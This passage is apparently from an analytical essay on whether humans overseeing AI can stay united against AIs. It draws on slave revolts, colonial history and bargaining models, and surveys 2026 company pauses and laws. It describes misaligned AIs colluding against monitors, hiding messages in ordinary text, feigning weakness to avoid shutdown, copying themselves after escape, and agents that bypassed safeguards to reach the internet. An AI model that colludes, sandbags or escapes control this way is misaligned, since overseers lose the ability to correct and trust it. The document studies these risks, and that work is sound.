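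The biggest difference in the controllers' favour may be that they don't have to offer an obedient AI freedom in return for its help. France and Spain had to compete for the rebels of Saint-Domingue by offering them freedom, because those men were already armed and could choose whom to fight for. If a government's AIs reliably follow orders, it can use them in a war without giving up any control over them. Competing offers of freedom would become a problem if AIs could refuse orders or quietly do bad work, or if one faction wanted help from another's AIs. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues for giving AIs legal freedoms before they reach that position, so that they have less reason to revolt.

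AIs have an advantage in speed. If an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it gets almost a year's worth of thinking time while a committee takes a week to respond to a warning. An escaped AI could also copy itself onto as many computers as it could get hold of, whereas a slave who escaped to the mountains was still only one person.

Slaveholders also usually had better weapons and organisation than the people they ruled, and they had often seen revolts before. People controlling an AI much more capable than themselves would be at a disadvantage. They might not have thought of some of the AI's best plans, and they might depend on other AIs to explain what it was doing. In this respect they would be more like the Aztecs than the slaveholders, except that the gap in ability could be far larger than the one between Cortés and Moctezuma.

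### Atlantis in 1500

Kokotajlo has also used colonial history to argue that AIs don't have to be united to take over. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, thought it implausible that AIs would all naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition. In an online discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replied that European powers were constantly at war with each other and still divided up much of the world. He imagines a Native American who expects the laws and treaties that keep peace among Europeans to protect his own people too, and is disastrously wrong.

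A critic replied that AIs would start from a very different position, because people will build them and place them throughout society, each serving a particular owner. To the critic, it wasn't obvious why they would form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo responded with a thought experiment about Atlantis, an island in the middle of the Atlantic that Europeans discover in 1500. Its people have the technology of ancient Greece and large deposits of gold, coal and oil. Cliffs surround the island, so nobody can land an army without permission.

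The Atlanteans trade with the Europeans, buy some as slaves and hire others as servants and craftsmen. Their religious laws forbid them to learn any European language or understand any European idea. For example, they are allowed to fire a gun but not to know how it works. Kokotajlo adds these laws because he expects people won't be able to keep up with AI research however hard they try.

By 1800 Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1. They run nearly the whole economy, including management and research, and are much better with the new weapons. They arrived gradually, though, and on terms the Atlanteans chose. Kokotajlo finds it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in control, and he thinks they should have been worried in 1500.

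It's hard to disagree with him about Atlantis, but the story leaves out most of what the critic was asking about. The Europeans arrive as adults, with their own languages and loyalties, and the Atlanteans can't read their letters or change their wishes. In a closer parallel, the Atlanteans would buy European infants, raise them in separate households and dismiss any who showed signs of disloyalty. That would probably make a revolt harder. The mamluks are a reason not to rely on it too much, since their masters also bought them young and trained them for loyalty, although the mamluks lived together in barracks.

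The story also doesn't involve quarrels among the Atlanteans. They could agree about everything and still lose control by depending on people whose work they didn't understand. If Kokotajlo is right, disunity might make the Atlanteans lose control sooner, but perfect unity wouldn't prevent the loss unless they used that unity to limit how many Europeans they let in.

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that an analogy can give the impression of a credible model of AI where none exists. This objection applies to Atlantis, because Kokotajlo chose its laws and cliffs to match what he already believed about AI. *Enslaved Minds*, an academic study, uses slavery and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers overthrow humanity, to ask whether intelligent machines would be justified in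 rebelling. The play is no better evidence than Atlantis about whether such a rebellion could succeed. The events in Saint-Domingue and Egypt, by contrast, really happened and were not designed to make a point about AI.

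## Whether AIs would be more united than the people overseeing them

Many slave revolts failed because somebody informed on the plotters, so slaveholders could often quarrel and still keep control. Disunity among the people overseeing AIs would likewise be less dangerous if the AIs were also divided than if they stuck together and set human groups against each other.

### Why AIs might not act as one

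Barnett and Assadi expect future conflicts to be mainly between mixed groups of humans and AIs. Barnett points out that a single country or company rarely holds close to 80 percent of the total power or wealth, and he doesn't see why one group of AIs would. Rival companies will train different AIs, and even copies of one model might compete if each sought resources for itself. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating only gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

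Assadi relies on bargaining theory, in which even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Suppose two AIs with rival owners consider seizing both owners' data centres. They face two problems that intelligence doesn't remove. Each needs to know how much the other could help, but an AI that revealed its best hacking methods would teach the other how to block them. Each also has to worry that the stronger AI could take everything afterwards.

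AIs might try to build trust by reading each other's code, but reading code doesn't always reveal what it will do. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for checking that a state was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The code had to look harmless to expert judges but secretly let the state pass off other objects as warheads. AIs would probably be better than people at spotting such tricks, but they'd also be better at hiding them.

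Even if AIs were far better than people at coordinating, they might not unite against humans. *The case for AI property rights* compares Amazon, which organises hundreds of thousands of workers, with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't rob him, because it needs the legal system they share. The essay's main counterexample is 19th-century Tasmania, where colonists killed much of the native population and there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Assadi concludes that people would be in more danger if a separate, very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them than if many kinds of AI gradually joined human organisations.

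Divided AIs could still do people a lot of harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AIs in a standoff like the Cold War might fail to reach a bargain, and that the worst such failures could cause human extinction.

### Why AIs might side with one another

One plan for controlling misaligned AIs is to have them supervise each other, on the theory that AIs with conflicting goals should be willing to report one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives several reasons why this might not work. Very good reasoners might think alike, so they could predict each other's choices and coordinate without communicating. People would be less able to take part in this coordination. AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text, or agree to build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals.

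The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that powerful parties often exploit weaker ones, even when the powerful parties hate each other, because they talk to each other much more than they talk to the weak. For example, two rival industrial nations might want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is attractive, but before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet several times to discuss trade and borders. Each guesses what the tribe is doing, the second nation makes the first a better offer, and they divide the land between them.

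A commenter replied that real colonial powers competed fiercely and fought each other, with local peoples on both sides. The essay's author asked how often the colonised came out ahead. The commenter answered that some peoples, such as the Cherokees, did much better than others, and that their choice of allies seems to have mattered. Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala gained some privileges but became Spanish subjects. Their case suggests that both have a point, since rivalry among powerful groups can give weaker ones some choice even when none of the options is good.

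The same commenter thought the essay had overlooked the more hopeful possibility that AIs would differ in how much they cared about people. Those that cared somewhat could form a coalition with humans, and the rest might band together in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This would be dangerous, but people would have some AIs on their side.

Another commenter suggests running AIs as services that forget each request after answering it, to make it harder for them to conspire. Such an AI might review a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, a building's design, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This seems a good safeguard for narrow jobs. But an agent that works alone on a project for hours has to remember what it is doing, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want such agents.

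AIs might also prefer each other as allies because humans have more wealth to take. Suppose humans own 80 percent of all wealth and two AIs own 10 percent each. If the AIs rob the humans together and split everything equally, each ends up with 50 percent. If one AI reports the other, the humans give it the other's wealth, so it ends up with 20 percent. If a failed plot leaves the plotters with nothing, an AI that cares only about its expected wealth will join the plot rather than report it when the chance of success is above 40 percent. The humans could raise that threshold to 70 percent by leaving the AI that reports the plot with 35 percent, but they might not be willing to pay that much, and the AI might not believe they would.

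A plot among AIs would be more likely to be betrayed if it had more members, but their number matters less than how differently they think. If ten AIs from different developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of informing, the chance that none does is 11 percent. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, with the same 20 percent chance of informing, it is 80 percent.

GT-HarmBench tested how 15 leading models act in about 2,000 dangerous situations, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In one, two states race to build autonomous drones. The models chose the socially beneficial action 62 percent of the time, so they are far from cooperating automatically. But the benchmark tests cooperation for everyone's good, and an AI that did badly might still reliably help other AIs in a plot. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026)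 reports that around 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages in 2026 and got round some of the constraints on them. Fortunato thinks they were trying to complete their tasks, which suggests that AIs can work together against human restrictions without sharing a grievance. The incident is weaker evidence that AIs with rival owners or conflicting goals would work together.

### How an opponent gains from a divided movement

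People can be slow to unite even against a common threat. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why workers whose jobs AI is already taking get so little help from those whose jobs it will take later. They model a struggle between a movement that wants AI to assist workers and an opponent that wants AI to replace them without restriction. The opponent consists of companies and people, not AIs, but the model is general enough to apply to other conflicts.

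The two sides fight a series of battles, which could be lawsuits or votes. The workers' movement has a total strength of 1, divided equally among *m* parts. Its opponent has a total strength of *s*, divided among *n* parts. One part from each side fights in each battle, and its chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so the workers win a battle with probability

1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

Each victory moves the front line one step. The workers win the whole struggle if they get *n* battles ahead before falling *m* battles behind. The probability of this is

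[1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*]/[1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m* + *n*)],

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) in the special case where *sm* = *n*. The table gives the workers' chance of winning against an opponent that is twice as strong in total.

| | Workers united | Workers in two parts | Workers in four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent united | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| Opponent in eight parts | 75% | 75% | 33% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent. In their model, a movement facing a weak or divided opponent may lose nothing by splitting in two. If the opponents were AIs, their divisions could therefore make up for much of the disunity among humans. But the model fixes the number of parts at the start, whereas AIs might fight separately for years and then combine within hours.

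The second half of the model is about whether the workers will unite. Suppose illustrators are losing work to AI now and accountants expect to lose it later. Uniting would raise their chance of beating a united opponent from 24 to 33 percent, but each member must give up an amount *c* now, and any member can veto it. If the movement wins, each member gains *b* every year afterward. An accountant who discounts the future at a rate *r* values those gains at *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1). She will agree to unite only if this value, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is at least *c*. That requires *b* to be at least 0.54 times *c* at a discount rate of 5 percent, and at least 6.8 times *c* at 50 percent.

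Impatience is one of five weaknesses that Park and Tegmark identify. The accountant might also underestimate how much AI will hurt her, or believe she will profit from it. She might think the opponent is too weak to need her attention, or too strong for her help to matter. For example, if she thinks the opponent is 20 times as strong as her side, uniting seems to raise the chance of victory by only about 2 percentage points. With a 5 percent discount rate, she then needs a yearly benefit of at least 2.3 times the cost, about four times as much as before.

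An opponent can gain by encouraging any of these attitudes. Park and Tegmark quote statements by AI leaders that would do so if people took them at face value, such as computer scientist Rich Sutton's remark that succession to AI is inevitable, but they acknowledge that such statements don't prove an intention to divide anyone. A clearer case is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group created by the packaging industry and its associates. Its advertisements blamed pollution on individuals and, in Park and Tegmark's account, split environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. These examples fit the model, but testing it would also require counting the times such tactics failed.

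An AI that wanted more autonomy could use similar tactics and tailor them to each group. It might truthfully tell accountants that their pensions would grow faster if AIs ran more companies. Accountants who believed it would have a reason to oppose restrictions, even if they liked the illustrators.

### When trade protects people

Offers like this suggest that people might keep some power over AIs because AIs need things from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how long that could last. In the model, humans and an AI divide all resources between them, and Mohseni examines whether the division leaves people better off than they were before AI, when they had all the resources but could do less with them.

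If AI makes each unit of resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third of all resources to live as well as before. Call the share they need *x*ₕ. The AI, for its part, could produce some fraction θ of its full output without human help. If it cares nothing about people, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources for their help, since beyond that it would do better alone. It also has to leave people at least a share *x̄* to sustain the workers and infrastructure it uses. There is a division that makes both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

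θ < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x̄*).

Suppose people need a third of the resources and *x̄* is 5 percent. If the AI can do half its work without them, it will give up as much as half the resources, which is more than enough. If it can do 80 percent without them, it will give up at most a fifth, which is too little. The condition doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is. Making the AI a thousand times more productive multiplies its output with and without human help by the same amount, so the share it will give up stays the same.

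Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that people end up better off, because the AI might take most of the gains from trade. Suppose a breakdown in relations would halve people's welfare, perhaps because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then offer them barely more than they would have after a breakdown, and they would accept, even though they'd be much worse off than before AI. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings and found that the condition held in 62 percent of them, but trade alone left people better off in only 37 percent. Those figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

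People can also get better terms by threatening damage. If a fight would destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, the largest share of resources it would give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. For example, an AI that can do 80 percent of its work alone, and would lose 20 percent of its output in a fight, would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources. But the same damage matters less as the AI grows. An attack that destroys 200 units of output takes 20 percent from an AI that makes 1,000 units, but only 0.2 percent from one that makes 100,000.

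Competition among AIs could also help people, but only while people have something to offer them. If several AIs need human partners, they will bid against each other until people get the full value of their help, 1 − θ, where θ is the share of the work an AI can do alone. But an AI that can do 99 percent of its work alone won't pay more than 1 percent of the work's value, however many rivals it has.

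### Two chip suppliers

Human disunity can destroy people's bargaining power with AIs well before AIs stop needing them. Mohseni proves that if any one of several identical human groups can supply what an AI needs, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal.

Suppose an AI's output is worth 1,000 a year if it can buy chips from one company and 400 if it can't, so it would pay up to 600 for them. Two identical companies make the chips. Each earned 100 a year before AI but would now earn only 40 without the AI's business. If the first company asks for 300, the second can win the order by asking for 299. The first then asks for 298, and so on down to 40, below which neither gains by selling to the AI. Both companies end up with 40, less than they earned before AI, even though the AI needs their chips for most of its output.

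Now suppose the companies negotiate as one. Without a deal they would earn 80 together, so any price between 80 and 600 benefits both them and the AI. If the two sides divide the gain equally, the price is 340, or 170 for each company. By uniting, the companies have created a chokepoint, an input that the AI can get from only one supplier or one united group of suppliers. Similarly, a government that restricts chip exports, as the United States does, has much less leverage if the buyer can get equivalent chips elsewhere.

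This unity would be hard to maintain. Either company could secretly offer to supply the AI alone for 300. The AI would save 40, the defecting company would gain 130, and its partner would fall back to 40. The AI could get such an offer by asking both companies for a price, without having to persuade anyone that AIs deserve freedom.

The result is more extreme than in most real markets. If each company could make only half the chips the AI needed, the AI would have to deal with both, and neither would have to accept 40. Companies that bid against each other every year might also learn not to undercut each other, as cartels do. Suppliers may also differ in what they would earn without a deal. If one would earn 40 and the other 70, the first can win by asking for just under 70, though that is still less than the 100 it earned before AI.

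A chokepoint also protects only the people who control it. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the input. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI can do about 92 percent of its work without human help. The other 95 percent already depend on the AI's goodwill when it can do half of its work alone. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the larger group has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. So a united group of suppliers could keep its leverage over AI and still leave most people worse off.

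### What the bargaining model assumes

Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that as AIs become more capable they will need people less, gain bargaining power and have less to fear from human attacks, while people will have more to lose. But new technology has often created new work for people, and if it keeps doing so, AIs might never become fully independent of them.

He also argues that once AIs don't need people, people will do as well as before only if AIs care about them. How much AIs would have to care depends on their goals. If an AI can always use more resources, and values them more as it becomes more capable, its goals have to match people's almost perfectly. An AI that could be satisfied with less would need much less alignment. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything people have, people would lose nothing when trade ended.

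Most of the model treats all AIs as a single party, though whether they would act as one is disputed. Mohseni relaxes this assumption and finds that division among AIs carries its own risk, because misaligned ones can take over without planning it together. Suppose well-aligned AIs leave people 30 percent of the resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to make more copies of themselves. AIs monitor each other, and a misaligned AI that gets caught loses half its resources. When nearly all the AIs are well aligned, they catch 90 percent of the misaligned ones. A misaligned AI can then expect to lose 45 percent of its resources, which is more than the 30 percent that well-aligned AIs give up. But misaligned AIs don't report each other, so a smaller share of them gets caught as their numbers grow. They die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over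 if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population being monitored.

### Why humans and AIs might fail to make peace

Humans and AIs might fight even if both would be worse off for it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AIs with roughly human-level abilities and goals that conflict with ours. As in the war that Salib and Goldstein imagine, there should be some division of what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting, but he thinks they might still fail to agree on it, for three reasons.

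Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, humans put their chance of winning at 80 percent and AIs put their own at 60 percent. Humans would then want at least 64 percent of the resources and AIs at least 48 percent, which adds up to 112 percent. Goldstein argues that such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought this kind of war before and a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Some people might also be so used to obedient AIs that they never consider losing.

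AIs could add to the confusion by hiding what they can do. In Mohseni's model, if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI pretends to be weaker as long as it gives up little by pretending and is likely to succeed. Well-aligned AIs do this too if they value continuing to operate. This might look like a conspiracy, although each AI would be responding separately to the same rule.

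The balance of power might also change quickly, which creates a commitment problem. If people expect AIs to be much stronger next year, they may prefer to attack while they can still win. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. Some compromises would also shift the balance, such as AIs accepting an off switch or people letting AIs improve themselves. Mohseni suggests binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt their development, though the binding mechanism would have to keep working even if the AIs later became smart enough to look for ways around it that people hadn't foreseen.

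Goldstein's third reason is that a war between humans and AIs could be harder to limit. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or by stopping at a river, because each side can see the line and has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

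Goldstein treats humans and AIs each as a unit, though he doesn't think AIs would need a government to fight. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ them, then pool money and protect each other, or wage a guerrilla war without much coordination. But they would need something like a government to make peace, because a truce with one group of AIs wouldn't bind the others. Nor would a truce with one group of people bind the rest. If any of 20 states could break a truce by attacking AIs, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a breach would be about 33 percent a year, and AIs might attack first rather than wait for one.

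Goldstein would also try to keep AIs from uniting. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who faces a mob of twenty. The mob could easily overpower him, but only if its members can coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, to make coordination harder, and giving them rights within existing states, so that they identify with those states rather than with each other. The first suggestion could worsen human disunity, since very different AIs would most likely come from many developers, each of which could defect. A single developer could train several very different AIs, but it would have little commercial reason to pay for more than the best one.

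## How united the people overseeing AI are in 2026

Making it hard for AIs to unite would help less if the people overseeing them were just as divided. No coalition yet controls all advanced AI, so no one can observe one breaking up. But since 2023, companies and governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to hold AI back and whether to do so together.

### Companies that slow down alone

Anthropic was due to begin pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, in November 2026, but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and tighter security around the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to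 January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing frontier AI to projects such as alignment.

OpenAI has paused training twice, each time after a model gained access it shouldn't have had. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a hacking test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because one had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" gives the dates of that pause as 20 September to 1 October.

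A company in a plain prisoner's dilemma would never hold back while its rivals carried on. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. Perhaps the companies now fear the danger enough to think restraint is in their interest even if rivals carry on. Amodei also describes a commercial motive. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This lets restraint spread without an agreement, at least while the best engineers care about it and can choose their employer. But a careful company at the front also makes its rivals speed up, an objection that Mowshowitz (2026) raises against Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing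 the Frontier Essay*.

The delay probably does little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from a second promise, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

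| Measure | Estimated delay | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
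| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. Amodei wrote in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the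 edge of the Grand Canyon.

A longer delay would be much easier for a company to bear if its rivals waited too, but public support for a joint slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

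The antitrust suit also cites *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI employees' July appeal to the US government, which reached 1,386 signatories. The suit uses as evidence their admission that each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow."

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. So they would presumably accept all the pauses so far. But even if the suit fails, it may make company lawyers wary of the next joint appeal. Antitrust law exists to break up agreements between rivals, and it seems to work, since cartels tend not to last long.

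The leaders also want somewhat different things. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI has promised to develop standards alongside other companies "with or without government support", and to seek international rules on when development should slow or stop. Amodei would stop if he came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but for now he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

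The companies are becoming more alike in what they say and in what they are willing to do alone, but they have not yet agreed to any joint limits.

### Staff, owners and boards

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, but disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. They are also divided over whether to keep future models only for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse but leave a few people with tools nobody else had.

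Nearly everyone in that dispute wants humans to stay in control, but a report the next day suggested a deeper division. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) says some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman made a similar point. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

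Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

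It's hard to know how much weight to give this. The sources were anonymous, and competitors gain if the public thinks Anthropic wants to put a machine in charge. Amodei's earlier remarks are also milder than the headlines. He has said that people should hand some "life-critical" decisions to AI, and that in many other cases they should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A hospital that lets an AI set drug doses still controls it if the doctors can take the job back. Still, if the report is right, some of the people with the closest access to these systems would give up control on principle, without any AI bribing them. So far they seem to want an orderly handover once AIs have proved safe, which is different from helping AIs against other humans.

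Staff who want to slow down are also up against large financial interests. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, has compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and urged companies to coordinate. But roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in shares. Many people outside AI companies therefore have a financial reason to dislike a long pause.

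In 2023 OpenAI's board learned that its formal powers were weak against such interests. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought the mission required it. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

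The episode shows that a body with the legal right to act can find almost nobody willing to carry out its decision. It didn't test whether a board would stop a dangerous AI, because the directors never said they were doing that. A board that ordered a profitable model shut down would need the same engineers to obey, though in 2026 more of them might agree with it.

AI companies are becoming more divided internally, mostly over how much caution is enough, even as their leaders' public positions move closer together.

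### What the laws require

American states have mostly copied one another. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers explained in November. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state.

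These rules also resemble the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to show how it meets both the code and California's law, which suggests that their requirements don't differ much.

But the EU has also relaxed its timetable. Its AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, including a duty to design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. The main group of these duties was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since late July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review. The delay doesn't cover the separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, but it is still a fair example of how a legislature can weaken an oversight arrangement without repealing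 it. Similarly, easily amended constitutions can survive while losing their restraints on presidents.

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

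The White House and some members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the White House returned to the idea. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety rules.

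Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

A bill in California might do more to help companies cooperate. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers may use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both rules would start in April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion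 on such research in the past year. (Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.) If the law required companies to wait, they wouldn't need an agreement with each other to do so, and the antitrust problem would mostly disappear.

Governments are converging on requiring disclosure, and the largest developers can probably afford to comply. But governments still disagree widely about whether an official should be able to make a company stop.

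### Who decides what the military may do

In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed publicly over who should set limits on the use of AI. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, after Anthropic rejected a final demand, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that a foreign enemy might subvert. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

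OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Trump's order, and said the deal contained similar limits. Even if those limits are effective, the speed of the deal shows how little leverage one company has when its customer can go to another, like either of the two chip suppliers in Mohseni's bargaining model. If every leading developer had refused together, the department would have had to accept their terms, build its own models or force them to comply. The developers might also have faced another antitrust suit.

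Both sides could say they were defending human control. Anthropic wanted any decision to kill to remain with people, while the department didn't want a private company to overrule an elected government. Anthropic's own position also depends on what others do, as in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too. Amodei said in the same month that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first.

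This counts as a split, but neither side did anything irreversible, and they were on speaking terms again by September, when Amodei joined other AI executives at the White House for Trump's announcement.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The promises are therefore hard to break, and they don't bind the United States or China, the two countries whose restraint matters most.

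The United States and China have become more divided over AI in some ways and more cooperative in others. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are, closing a gap that Chinese laboratories had relied on. Yet the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

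Amodei would continue both policies. His plan calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. He argues that a lead over China gives American companies room to be careful. Lifland doubts the lead is long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, more than any American lead would allow. He thinks the United States should pause now to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

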